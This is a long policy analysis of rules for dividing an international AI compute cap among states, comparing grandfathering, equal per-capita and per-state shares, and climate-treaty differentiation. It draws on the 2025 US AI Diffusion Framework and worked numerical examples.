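If states announce a future base year, each chip a state installs before then increases its quota. Suppose states A and B have 60 and 20 units of compute and agree to divide a cap of 100 in proportion to the stocks they hold twelve months from now. Each can either buy nothing or double its stock.

| | B buys nothing | B doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A buys nothing | A 75, B 25 | A 60, B 40 |
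| A doubles | A 86, B 14 | A 75, B 25 |

Each country gets a larger quota by doubling its compute, whatever the other does. If both double, their quotas are the same as if neither had, but they own 160 units and have to switch off 60. In the meantime they can use the extra chips to train large models, which the treaty may let them keep. The rush would therefore increase the danger that the treaty was supposed to reduce.

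The incentive to add chips differs between states. With a fixed cap C, an extra chip adds about (C/K) × (1 − s) to a state's quota, where K is the present world stock and s is the state's share of it. If the cap equals the present world stock, the United States gains 0.28 of a chip's worth of quota for each chip it adds, and India gains 0.98. The American gain is smaller because each new chip also reduces the quota attached to the many chips the United States already has. But India could not easily act on its stronger incentive. Factories cannot double their output within months, so in a rush states would bid against each other for a limited supply, and the United States could refuse export licences to its rivals.

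Grandfathering also discourages restraint. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of legal, economic and political research on environmental rules, finds that the practice removes the incentive to cut use before regulation begins. A government that slowed its own AI developers for safety reasons would lose quota to governments that did not. The review also finds that grandfathering is sometimes the only possible mechanism.

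A base year in the past would end the rush, since nobody can install chips retroactively, but quotas would no longer match what states have. If A and B signed in year 2 with a cap equal to their combined stock of 560 units, and used year 0 as the base, A's quota would be 420 and B's 140. B would have to switch off 180 working units while A could install 180 new ones. An early base year thus removes one of the better reasons for grandfathering, which is that it avoids disruption.

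Averaging shares over three years would be a compromise, since purchases in the final year would affect only a third of the result. Negotiators could also set the base date at the day talks opened. Knight's later paper offers a justification for this, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagines a man, Louis, who deliberately acquires an expensive taste and then asks others to pay for it. Most people think they owe him nothing. Similarly, a company that bought chips after it knew a cap was coming could not complain that it had relied on the old rules. This base date works only if the talks are short, because after two years of negotiation about 90 percent of the world's chips would be newer than the base date.

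Regularly updating the baseline would make the incentive to use more compute permanent. Bornstein and Bedi propose giving companies free allowances based on their current output, and mention the EU's two-year rolling average as one way to measure it. Each company's allowance is its output, in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for energy use per FLOP. This rewards efficient chips, but a company that runs more FLOP this year gets a larger allowance later. A world cap could work on that basis only if governments scaled all the allowances down to fit under it.

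### Partial grandfathering

States could set aside a minimum for poor countries and grandfather the rest. In the six-party example, if India and the African Union each received 5 units first and all six parties then divided the remaining 90 in proportion to their present shares, India would have 6.8 units instead of 2 and the African Union 5.9 instead of 1. The United States, the largest holder, would have 64.8 instead of 72, a reduction of only a tenth. This approach follows Knight's view that basic needs come before any claim from past use.

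Another version would protect only compute that serves customers. Bornstein and Bedi's cap covers this commercial use and exempts training, because they want to save energy without restricting research. A treaty on frontier AI would need to focus on training instead. It could grandfather the chips that run existing services, where customers' reliance is strongest, and divide the compute for frontier training by some other rule. If services used 70 of the 100 units, the United States would keep about 50 of them, and the parties would bargain over the other 30. The same chips can often do both jobs, so inspectors would have to make sure that protected chips were not training new models.

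Governments could also phase out grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi give the simplest formula, in which a company's allowance is its historical use multiplied by a factor below one that governments lower over time. A treaty might cut every grandfathered quota by a quarter of its original size each year, reaching zero after four years. If chips last four years, quotas would at first fall faster than chips wear out, because most of today's chips are new. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, only about 2 percent of today's chips would wear out in the first year and 70 percent in the fourth.

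| Years after the cap | American chips still working (units) | American quota, fading by a quarter a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 1 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 66 | 36 |
| 3 | 51 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The United States would have to switch off or export 17 working units in the first year. If the quotas followed the life of the chips instead, no owner would lose a working chip, but the present distribution would barely change for two years and then collapse in the fourth. An intermediate schedule, with small reductions at first and larger ones later, would probably be easier to accept.

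A rule that phases out grandfathered shares needs a second rule for allocating the compute it releases. If 100 grandfathered units shrink by 25 a year, all 100 will be available to reallocate after four years. Climate negotiators have most often proposed moving from past use towards equal shares per person.

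## Equal shares per person

Under equal per-capita shares, a state's part of the cap depends only on how many people live there. If p is the state's population and P is the world's, the quota is

Q = C × p / P

Suppose the cap equals the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, each person's share is 1/480 of an H100, or roughly 18 hours of one chip's time a year. The six parties would get the following quotas.

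| Party | Compute now (units) | Equal share (units) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4 | −68 |
| China | 10 | 17 | +7 |
| European Union | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| India | 2 | 18 | +16 |
| African Union | 1 | 19 | +18 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 37 | +27 |

If compute were capped at the present world stock and divided equally per person, the United States would have to switch off 94 percent of its compute. It could keep all its chips only if the cap were 18 times that stock, a level the world would reach in nearly two and a half years at the current growth rate. China would go from a seventh of the American total to more than four times as much, and the US government would probably mind that reversal more than the loss of compute.

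India's quota would be nine times its present compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed by 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, India's 18 units would need at least 2 gigawatts. All of India's data centres, including those not used for AI, had about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, according to ABP Live. India might still catch up within a few years, since companies have announced gigawatt-scale projects there, which total 5 gigawatts according to Europe 2031.

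The African Union would get 19 times its current compute. Its quota would need slightly more power than India's, and Europe 2031 lists no gigawatt-scale projects in Africa. At 2025 prices, the chips for its 18 extra units would cost about $96 billion, roughly 3 percent of the continent's yearly GDP, excluding buildings and power lines.

### From the 1991 essay to contraction and convergence

The equal-shares rule entered climate politics through a dispute over a ranking. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, listed India among the five largest net emitters of greenhouse gases. The institute had credited each country with a share of the oceans, soils and forests that absorb these gases, in proportion to the country's emissions. This was in effect grandfathering, because the biggest polluters got the biggest credit.

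Agarwal and Narain (1991), in *Global warming in an unequal world*, described making developing countries share the blame for global warming as "environmental colonialism". They instead divided the world's carbon sinks by population, and concluded that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. They also proposed permits that countries could trade. Grübler and Fujii (1991), in *Inter-generational and Spatial Equity Issues of Carbon Accounts*, gave every person an equal yearly right to emit, across generations as well as countries. The generational part has no equivalent for compute, because past use does not deplete it.

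India took the idea into the negotiations. In the final session at Kyoto in 1997, the African Group supported an Indian amendment on emission entitlements, according to slides by the climate campaigner Aubrey Meyer that reproduce part of the session (Meyer (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*). In 2007 India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that his country's emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries.

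Meyer's Global Commons Institute in London had by then turned equal shares into a plan he called contraction and convergence. The world's total emissions would fall to a safe level (contraction), and countries' entitlements would start at their current emissions and become equal per person by an agreed date (convergence). Ross Garnaut's 2008 climate review for Australian governments, reproduced in *C&C in Garnaut Report*, noted that India had promoted the plan and that Germany and Britain had discussed it favourably. According to a sympathetic article on the New Zealand news site Scoop, it was the African Group's official position for ten years. According to the institute's briefing *Contraction & Convergence*, Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's climate advisory committee, told Parliament in 2009 that he could not imagine a fair and achievable deal without "roughly equal rights per capita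 to emit" by mid-century. No climate treaty has adopted the plan, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target.

### An eight-year path for the United States and India

*Convergence formula*, the help page of an interactive emissions model, sets out the transition year by year. If s(y) is a state's share in year y and Y is the year of convergence, then

s(y+1) = s(y) + [p/P − s(y)] / (Y − y)

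Each year a state closes part of the gap between its current share and its equal share. It closes an eighth of the gap with eight years to go, a seventh with seven years to go, and so on. The American gap starts at 68 points, so the United States loses 8.5 points in the first year and a seventh of the remaining 59.5, again 8.5, in the second. India gains 2 points every year.

| Year | US share | India's share | US quota, fixed cap | India's quota, fixed cap | US quota, cap growing 50% a year | India's quota, cap growing 50% a year |
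|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 2% | 72 | 2 | 72 | 2 |
| 2 | 55% | 6% | 55 | 6 | 124 | 14 |
| 4 | 38% | 10% | 38 | 10 | 192 | 51 |
| 6 | 21% | 14% | 21 | 14 | 239 | 159 |
| 8 | 4% | 18% | 4 | 18 | 103 | 461 |

With a fixed cap, much of the reduction in the United States would happen as chips wore out. If the country bought no new chips for three years, it would never have to switch off more than 11 working units at a time, and in the fourth year, when the last of today's chips failed, it could install 38 new units. India would have to add a little under a quarter of a gigawatt a year, which looks manageable.

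Meyer's plan assumed a shrinking total, but governments might let a compute cap rise as safety methods improved. If the cap grew by half each year, the American quota would more than triple by year six, then fall by more than half in two years. India would end with 461 units. At today's efficiency, those units would need more than 50 gigawatts, while ABP Live expects India's data centres to reach 10 gigawatts by 2030.

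The path to equal shares matters as well as its end date. The help page offers a second version in which convergence starts slowly and speeds up. At its default setting, the United States would still have a 69 percent share after four of the eight years, and India less than 3 percent. India could accept the same convergence year as the United States and still get very little during the years when the technology might change most.

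Equal shares also require deciding whose population counts, and when. *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, an early reply to Agarwal and Narain, objected that developing countries' quotas would keep growing because most of the world's population growth was there. The help page's answer is a cut-off year, after which births no longer change a country's share. The cut-off would make little difference over eight years, but it mattered more to Meyer, whose illustrations ran to 2050.

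### What people would own in common

The case for equal shares of the atmosphere starts with the fact that nobody made it. It can absorb only a limited amount of gas, and everyone's emissions use up some of that capacity. Since nobody did anything to earn a larger share, an equal division is the only one that needs no special justification.

Chips fail the first step because companies design, manufacture and buy them, so a claim by everyone to 1/480 of a chip would amount to expropriation. But a compute treaty would divide the permission to run chips, just as Agarwal and Narain divided the permission to emit rather than the power stations. Nobody manufactures the permission to run chips. It becomes scarce only because states agree on a limit, so the common resource, if there is one, must be whatever the limit protects.

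One candidate for equal division is the total risk the world is willing to tolerate. Dangerous AI, like carbon dioxide, could harm people far from the country that produced it. If a Kenyan is as exposed to a reckless training run as a Californian, the Californian's income is a poor reason for giving her a larger say in how much risk to take. The Global Commons Institute made a similar point about climate damage, which economists had measured in dollars, making harm to poor people look small.

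However, the risk from compute depends on how it is used and how many separate developers can attempt a large training run, so it does not add up the way emissions do. A million chips answering customers' questions may be less dangerous than one such run. Under equal shares, about 8 million people's yearly compute, run at full speed, would be enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and roughly a hundred countries have at least that many people. A hundred possible frontier developers would probably be more dangerous than five. People's equal exposure to the risk is therefore a better argument for a low training threshold, or for an equal voice in setting it, than for spreading compute evenly.

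The other thing that could be shared equally is the benefit of the technology. The case for this has to rest on people's equal interest in a technology that will affect their work, health and schooling, because their contributions to it were unequal. Developers did train their models on the writing of hundreds of millions of people and build on publicly funded research, so it is at least awkward for them to claim that they made everything themselves. But *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes AI systems that underrepresent the languages and cultures of poorer countries, partly because researchers there find it harder to collect local data. Shares based on contribution would mostly go to English speakers. People's equal interest gives them a claim to services or income from AI, but not obviously a claim to have the machines nearby.

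The early reply to Agarwal and Narain called population a "quite unrelated" basis for dividing natural sinks, though it acknowledged some justice in their political argument. Whether that objection applies to compute depends on whether quotas should divide risks or benefits. Population has little to do with how much danger a country's chips create, but a great deal to do with how many people could benefit from them.

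### Needs, idle quotas and governments

Some populations may need more compute per person than others. A country with few doctors could gain more from a medical chatbot than a country with many, and an ageing population may want more help with care. Small states are also at a disadvantage because training a model in a national language takes about as much compute for 400,000 speakers as for 400 million. This is less serious if the training threshold is low. Iceland's equal share would be about 800 H100s, which could train a model at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days. Poverty is a harder problem, because a Qatari and a Malawian would get the same allowance. Climate negotiators dealt with this through a different principle, common but differentiated responsibilities.

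A more practical objection is that much of the compute would sit idle. The Global Majority paper cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology agency, showing that 27 percent of people in low-income countries and 37 percent of Africans have internet access, against 67 percent worldwide. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), also from the agency, reports that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI and more than 150 have none. The World Bank points out that local sites also need cheap, reliable electricity and many customers. If India and the African Union quickly tripled their compute, they would use 9 of their 37 units and leave 28 idle, while the United States switched off 68.

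If the cap exists to limit risk, idle chips are no loss, and fewer running chips might even be safer. States with spare quota could also sell it if the treaty allowed trade. Cancelling unused shares would be a poor solution because it would return them to countries that already have power stations and engineers, largely the same countries that grandfathering favours. The objection is strong against moving to equal shares at once. It is much weaker against an eight-year path for India, but still fairly strong for most African states, where eight years may not be enough.

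Equal shares per person would still go to governments. A ministry could use its country's allowance for surveillance, or lease all of it to a foreign company and spend the rent on itself, and citizens might never know the allowance existed. Every allocation rule has this problem, including grandfathering, but it does more damage to the case for equal shares because that case is based on individuals. Supporters would need to attach conditions that many governments would resent, such as publishing a record of who uses the quota.

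### A right to use compute or a right to host it

People can use data centres on other continents, and the World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders. Distance mainly affects applications that must respond immediately, such as live speech recognition and robot control. People could therefore have an equal right to use AI without any chips being moved.

In the worked example, American data centres would still run 72 units, but only 4 would go to American users and the other 68 to foreigners. American users would give up as much as under an equal right to host, but American companies would keep their chips and revenue, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

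The weakness of a right to use is that the host can withdraw it. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, notes that countries in the "Compute South" must rent chips that are under other countries' legal authority. Chinese companies now face this risk, because the American rule of November 2026 gives existing foreign data centres with Chinese customers ninety days to obtain licences. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. An Indian hospital system running on chips in Virginia would depend on Washington in the same way, unless the treaty barred hosts from cutting off a lawful user.

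Hosting gives a state more leverage, but less than its supporters hope. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Vietnam's territory hosts four positions in the AI supply chain while its own firms hold one, and that Switzerland's territory hosts one while its firms hold nine. They conclude that neither hosting positions nor having domestic firms hold them is enough to give a government control. ABP Live reports that Indian experts fear India will merely host other people's AI unless it has its own chips and enough power and water.

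The two rights suit different kinds of compute. People use services individually, so an equal allowance per person makes sense for services, wherever the chips are. In frontier training, one company or government decides how to use the equivalent of millions of allowances, and the number of states able to do such training matters more than the size of each person's share. For India, a sensible version of equal shares might be 4 units at home, for public services and uses that cannot tolerate delay, and guaranteed use of 14 more spread across several foreign countries, so that no single host could shut off most of its supply.

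## Equal shares per state: the US chip caps of 2025

Equal shares per person would give India a large quota and Luxembourg a tiny one. A rule of equal shares per state ignores that difference in size, just as the United Nations General Assembly gives both countries one vote. If N states join the agreement, each gets

Q = C / N

Each of the 193 UN members would receive 0.52 units out of 100, or about 89,000 H100-equivalents if the cap matched Stanford HAI's world total.

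| Party | UN member states | Compute now (units) | Equal per state (units) | Equal per person (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 72 | 0.5 | 4 |
| China | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 17 |
| European Union | 27 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 18 |
| African Union | 54 | 1 | 28 | 19 |
| Everyone else | 109 | 10 | 56.5 | 37 |

Equal shares would cut the United States' compute by more than 99 percent and India's small stock by three quarters. A bloc would also get less by joining as a single party than if its members joined separately. The EU, for example, would get 0.6 units instead of 14.

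The best argument for equal state shares is that a training run of a given size is as dangerous in Luxembourg as in India. If the aim is to stop any country from assembling a cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, every country should have the same ceiling. The US government used similar reasoning in January 2025, when it adopted the closest thing yet to country-by-country limits on compute.

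### Three tiers of countries

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Previous American controls had mostly targeted China and a small group of other countries. The new rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and it covered foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

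BIS then relaxed the requirement according to the destination. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Companies headquartered there could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and BIS would normally refuse licence applications for exports to them. The remaining countries, about 150, were in the middle tier.

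Each middle-tier country had the same ceiling, 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The ceiling was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached the ceiling and refuse them after that.

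BIS required exporters to attach purchase orders to their applications so that it could count chips against each country's cap. It promised to post a running total for each country on a public dashboard, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Chips that failed, or that their owners resold, would no longer count toward the cap.

A government could double its country's cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements as aligning the two countries' policies on export control, clean energy and technology security.

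BIS wanted middle-tier countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier. The cap initially allowed more than that. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 24 days, and Perkins Coie estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. But the cap was fixed until the end of 2027, so capped countries would have fallen further behind each year as the leaders built larger clusters.

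The ceilings for about 150 countries added up to some 7.7 million H100s, nearly half of the world stock Stanford HAI counted in 2026. However, BIS did not set the ceilings by dividing a world total. A country's ceiling would have stayed the same however many chips others bought, and the United States had no ceiling.

### Purchases outside the country cap

Buyers in a middle-tier country could obtain chips in four main ways, and only one of them used up the country's ceiling.

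| Route | Who could use it | Limit (H100s or share) | Used up the country's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer | About 1,700 a year per buyer | No |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer | About 50,000 per country to 2027 | Yes |
| National validated company | Companies from the top or middle tier that met American security standards | About 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
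| Universal validated company | Companies from the top tier that met the same standards | 7 percent of the company's compute in any one middle-tier country, 25 percent in all of them | No |

The White House expected the great majority of orders to be small, mostly from universities, hospitals and research organisations. But ten universities that each bought 1,700 H100s a year would together own 51,000 after three years, more than their country's ceiling.

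Large companies faced limits on where they could build, and American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Suppose an American cloud company owned 2 million H100-equivalents. It would have to keep at least 1 million in the United States and could place up to 500,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 140,000 in any one country. In India, that one company could install nearly three times as many chips as the national ceiling allowed.

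Local companies that passed the American security review could also go well beyond the ceiling. BIS set each company's allowance about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need, and several companies could qualify in one country. Two approved Indian companies could together have owned 640,000 H100s by 2027.

In practice, the equal ceiling applied only to larger purchases by buyers BIS had not vetted. A country's total compute would have depended much more on which companies decided to build there. Like grandfathering, the percentage limits also favoured companies that were already large, since 7 percent of Google's compute is far more than 7 percent of a small rival's.

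### Chips per million people

The same ceiling of 50,000 H100s works out very differently per person.

| Country | Population (millions, rounded) | H100s per million people | With a doubled ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 | 34 | 68 |
| Brazil | 213 | 235 | 470 |
| Poland | 38 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Luxembourg | 0.68 | 74,000 | 147,000 |

Under the caps, Luxembourg could buy over 2,000 times as many chips per person as India. Based on figures from Stanford HAI and Epoch AI, the United States now has about 36,000 H100-equivalents per million people. Luxembourg's cap was twice that level, and India's was about a thousandth of the US level.

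Such a ceiling restricts large countries and hardly matters to small ones. If India has 1.6 percent of the world's compute, it already has about 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times its old ceiling. Much of that compute would probably have come through the other routes, however. Luxembourg would have had little reason to buy 50,000 H100s except to rent them to foreigners.

Of the African Union's 54 UN members, 46 were in the middle tier, so together they could have bought 2.3 million H100s under ordinary licences, 46 times as many as India. The other eight, including Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, were in the bottom tier. Africa's total would have been hard to use, because each country had its own ceiling and most lacked the power stations or the money to reach it.

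Equal state shares are easier to defend as a minimum. The International Monetary Fund gives every member the same number of basic votes and adds more according to its financial stake. A compute treaty could similarly divide 10 of the 100 units equally among states and the other 90 by population. Each state would get about 8,900 H100-equivalents from the equal part, enough to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model in under a day and a half. Iceland's quota would rise from about 800 H100s to 9,600, while India's would fall only from 18 units to 16.3. This would largely solve the problem that small countries need as much compute as large ones to train a model in their own language.

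### Objections from governments and companies

The tiers split the European Union, with ten members, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland and Luxembourg, in the middle. For the top tier, BIS had selected countries that guarded against smuggling and had companies likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. The tiers did not track defence spending. In 2024 Poland spent a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other NATO member, and Spain spent one of the smallest.

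Goods move freely within the EU's single market, but the American rule treated companies differently depending on where they had their headquarters. A Polish company would have needed a licence to build a large data centre in Berlin and a German company would not, although BIS would normally have approved the Polish application. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on behalf of all EU members, including the favoured ones, on the day BIS released the rule. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limit.

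American chip and cloud companies mostly opposed the framework too. Nvidia said the framework would weaken American competitiveness, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed it before a change of president without proper consultation. The White House said officials had spent ten months talking to companies, allies and members of Congress. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits and keep the security standards. Anthropic, which buys computing power and does not sell chips, supported the controls and wanted a smaller exemption for small orders.

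Critics also warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This objection was weak in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers were struggling to supply their own market. It would have become stronger by 2027 if Chinese production had grown while the ceilings stayed fixed.

### From country caps to lists of approved buyers

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration published BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The main reasons given were the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It also issued three guidance documents that, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule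 Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, required companies to check more carefully where their chips ended up.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. In August 2026 BIS regulations still contained instructions for exporting to countries with a TPP allocation, although nobody enforced the allocations. In practice the older controls applied, and they required licences for exports to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). India, Brazil, Poland and Luxembourg were not among them, so most buyers there could import as many chips as they could afford.

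The United Arab Emirates was one of the 40 and negotiated its own terms. In May 2025 it agreed an AI cooperation framework with Washington, and Reuters reported that the two governments were discussing imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times the old ceiling for all of 2025 to 2027. In July 2026 BIS (2026) put part of the framework into law by giving the Emirati government and approved companies access to chips without a licence. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that everyone else there still needs one.

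BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists the approved buyers: the Emirati government's agencies, including the armed forces; two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42; and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. The list gives no quantity for any buyer. Under the 2025 framework, the Emirates would have known their ceiling for three years. The new arrangement allows them far more chips but lets Washington decide who may receive them.

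In November 2026 BIS (2026) released the replacement, the same rule that restricts foreign data centres with Chinese customers. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason for the requirements is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

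| Buyer | 2025 framework | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence, no ceiling | No licence, no ceiling |
| Indian or Polish company at home | Licence for large orders, ceiling of about 50,000 H100s per country | No licence, no ceiling |
| Brazilian company at home | Same as India and Poland | Licence, no fixed ceiling |
| American company in Brazil | Could use the company limits | No licence if the exporter reports the sale |
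| Emirati company at home | Same as India and Poland | Licence unless the company is on the approved list |

These rules cover ordinary sales, and any of the buyers could still need a licence for a data centre that rents a lot of compute to Chinese companies. The replacement is much more generous to India and Poland than the framework was, but not to every small buyer. A Brazilian university that wanted 100 H100s could have used the small-order exemption in 2025 but now needs a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule abolished that exemption, along with the validated-company scheme and the controls on model weights.

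The rule may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It also lets BIS add more countries (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A January rule (BIS, 2026) had already allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China, so American policy no longer follows fixed country tiers for either the most or the least restricted countries.

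### A cap imposed by one supplier

The framework is weak evidence about how states would behave under a quota. It ended before its caps could bind, so no country had to choose between obeying, smuggling and buying Chinese chips. It is also weak evidence about what states would accept in negotiations, because BIS chose the numbers and other governments could only react. The closest it came to a bargain was the offer to double a country's ceiling in return for security assurances, but the framework ended after four months, too soon to test that offer.

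The European commissioners objected more to the separate treatment of EU members than to the figure of 50,000. Governments seem to compare their quotas with those of their neighbours and allies, so applying the same formula to every state would avoid the complaint that did the most damage in Europe. But the formula would have to include the United States. That would be a very different proposal in Washington, because the framework protected the American lead by requiring American companies to keep half their compute at home, while an equal quota per state would almost eliminate that lead.

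BIS designed a practical way to count chips, with a single unit of measurement, purchase orders, a public total for each country and an exemption for small buyers. A treaty organisation could copy most of this, but enforcement would be harder to copy because it relied on BIS's power to refuse to license more chips. That power does not extend to chips that China makes for itself, and no foreign government has similar power over the chips that American companies install at home.

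## Common but differentiated responsibilities

The American compute caps of 2025 gave India and Luxembourg the same ceiling. Climate law has taken nearly the opposite approach since 1992. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), all states share a duty to protect the climate, but they owe different contributions. CBDR provides no formula for setting those contributions, and to apply it to compute, negotiators would first have to agree on why contributions should differ.

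### Three grounds in the texts of 1992

The best-known statement of common but differentiated responsibilities is Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 178 states adopted at the Earth Summit, according to a later United Nations review. It bases states' differing responsibilities on their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In the same principle, developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility because of the technology and money they command. Principle 6 gives special priority to the needs of developing countries, and Principle 3 recognises a right to development.

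These passages contain three separate grounds: responsibility for the problem, ability to pay and need for development. They can conflict, since a rich country may have done little to cause a problem and a poor country may need to develop in ways that make it worse.

Article 3 of the United Nations climate convention, also from 1992, adds "respective capabilities" to the phrase and provides that developed countries should therefore take the lead. It also protects countries that would bear an abnormal burden and affirms a right to sustainable development. The UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* mentions past emissions only in the preamble, which does not create obligations. There the parties note that most past and current emissions came from developed countries and that developing countries' share will grow to meet their needs. At Rio the United States, then the largest emitter, recorded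 that it accepted a leading role because of its wealth and expertise, but no liability. It thus accepted ability to pay as a ground for taking the lead and rejected responsibility as one.

### Kyoto, Byrd–Hagel and Paris

The convention listed the industrialised countries, including the former Soviet bloc, in its Annex I. In Berlin in 1995 the parties agreed that their next treaty would put no new commitments on countries outside the annex. That treaty, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, set binding limits only for Annex I countries. They were to reduce their combined emissions by at least 5 percent, and the United States was to go 7 percent below its 1990 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*.

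The US Senate had objected in advance. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution said the United States should not sign a climate agreement that limited Annex I emissions unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" their own emissions in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy (U.S. Senate, *S. Res. 98*, 1997). The senators counted 129 developing countries, including China, India and South Korea, and expected their emissions to overtake those of the rich countries as early as 2015.

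That October President Clinton promised to accept no binding obligations unless key developing nations would "meaningfully participate" (quoted in Kansas Legislature, 1998). His government later signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attributes the failure to ratify to the breach of the resolution. That is probably too simple, because the senators also objected to the cost, and a Chinese target would not have removed that objection. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the 95–0 vote for the resolution made that unlikely.

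The 2015 Paris Agreement ended the division between countries with emissions targets and countries without. Every state now pledges its own target and renews it every five years. The agreement keeps the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" but adds "in the light of different national circumstances", and it still requires developed countries to provide finance. American negotiators insisted that developed countries "should", not "shall", lead with economy-wide cuts, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

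Pledges of this kind cannot divide a fixed compute cap. If each of the six parties in the worked example pledged not to more than double its compute, the pledges would allow a total of 200 units, but the cap is 100. A quota treaty would fit the first Byrd–Hagel condition better than Kyoto did, because a quota above a country's present use is still a limit. India could have a quota of 18 units, nine times its present compute, and still be under a scheduled commitment. The second condition would be much harder to meet if the American quota were 4 units.

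### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, differentiates mainly by time. Under *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs", but could not exceed 0.3 kilograms in the meantime. It then had to make its cuts from the lower of 0.3 kilograms per person and its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, so it gained nothing by exceeding the ceiling. The ten-year delay was already in the article's earlier wording, and the United States ratified the protocol in 1988, so American objections to Kyoto were not objections to differentiation as such.

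The parties wrote separate timetables for later chemicals. Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs, an early replacement for the original chemicals, in 2013, then cut it by 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, and stop almost completely by 2030. For HFCs, coolants that warm the climate, one group of developing countries has a freeze from 2024 and the other from 2028.

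The parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, after China and India had made clear that they would not join without help. Its budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and is $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and its budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86 percent of them, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental talks, reported that the parties were due to negotiate the next three-year budget in November 2026.

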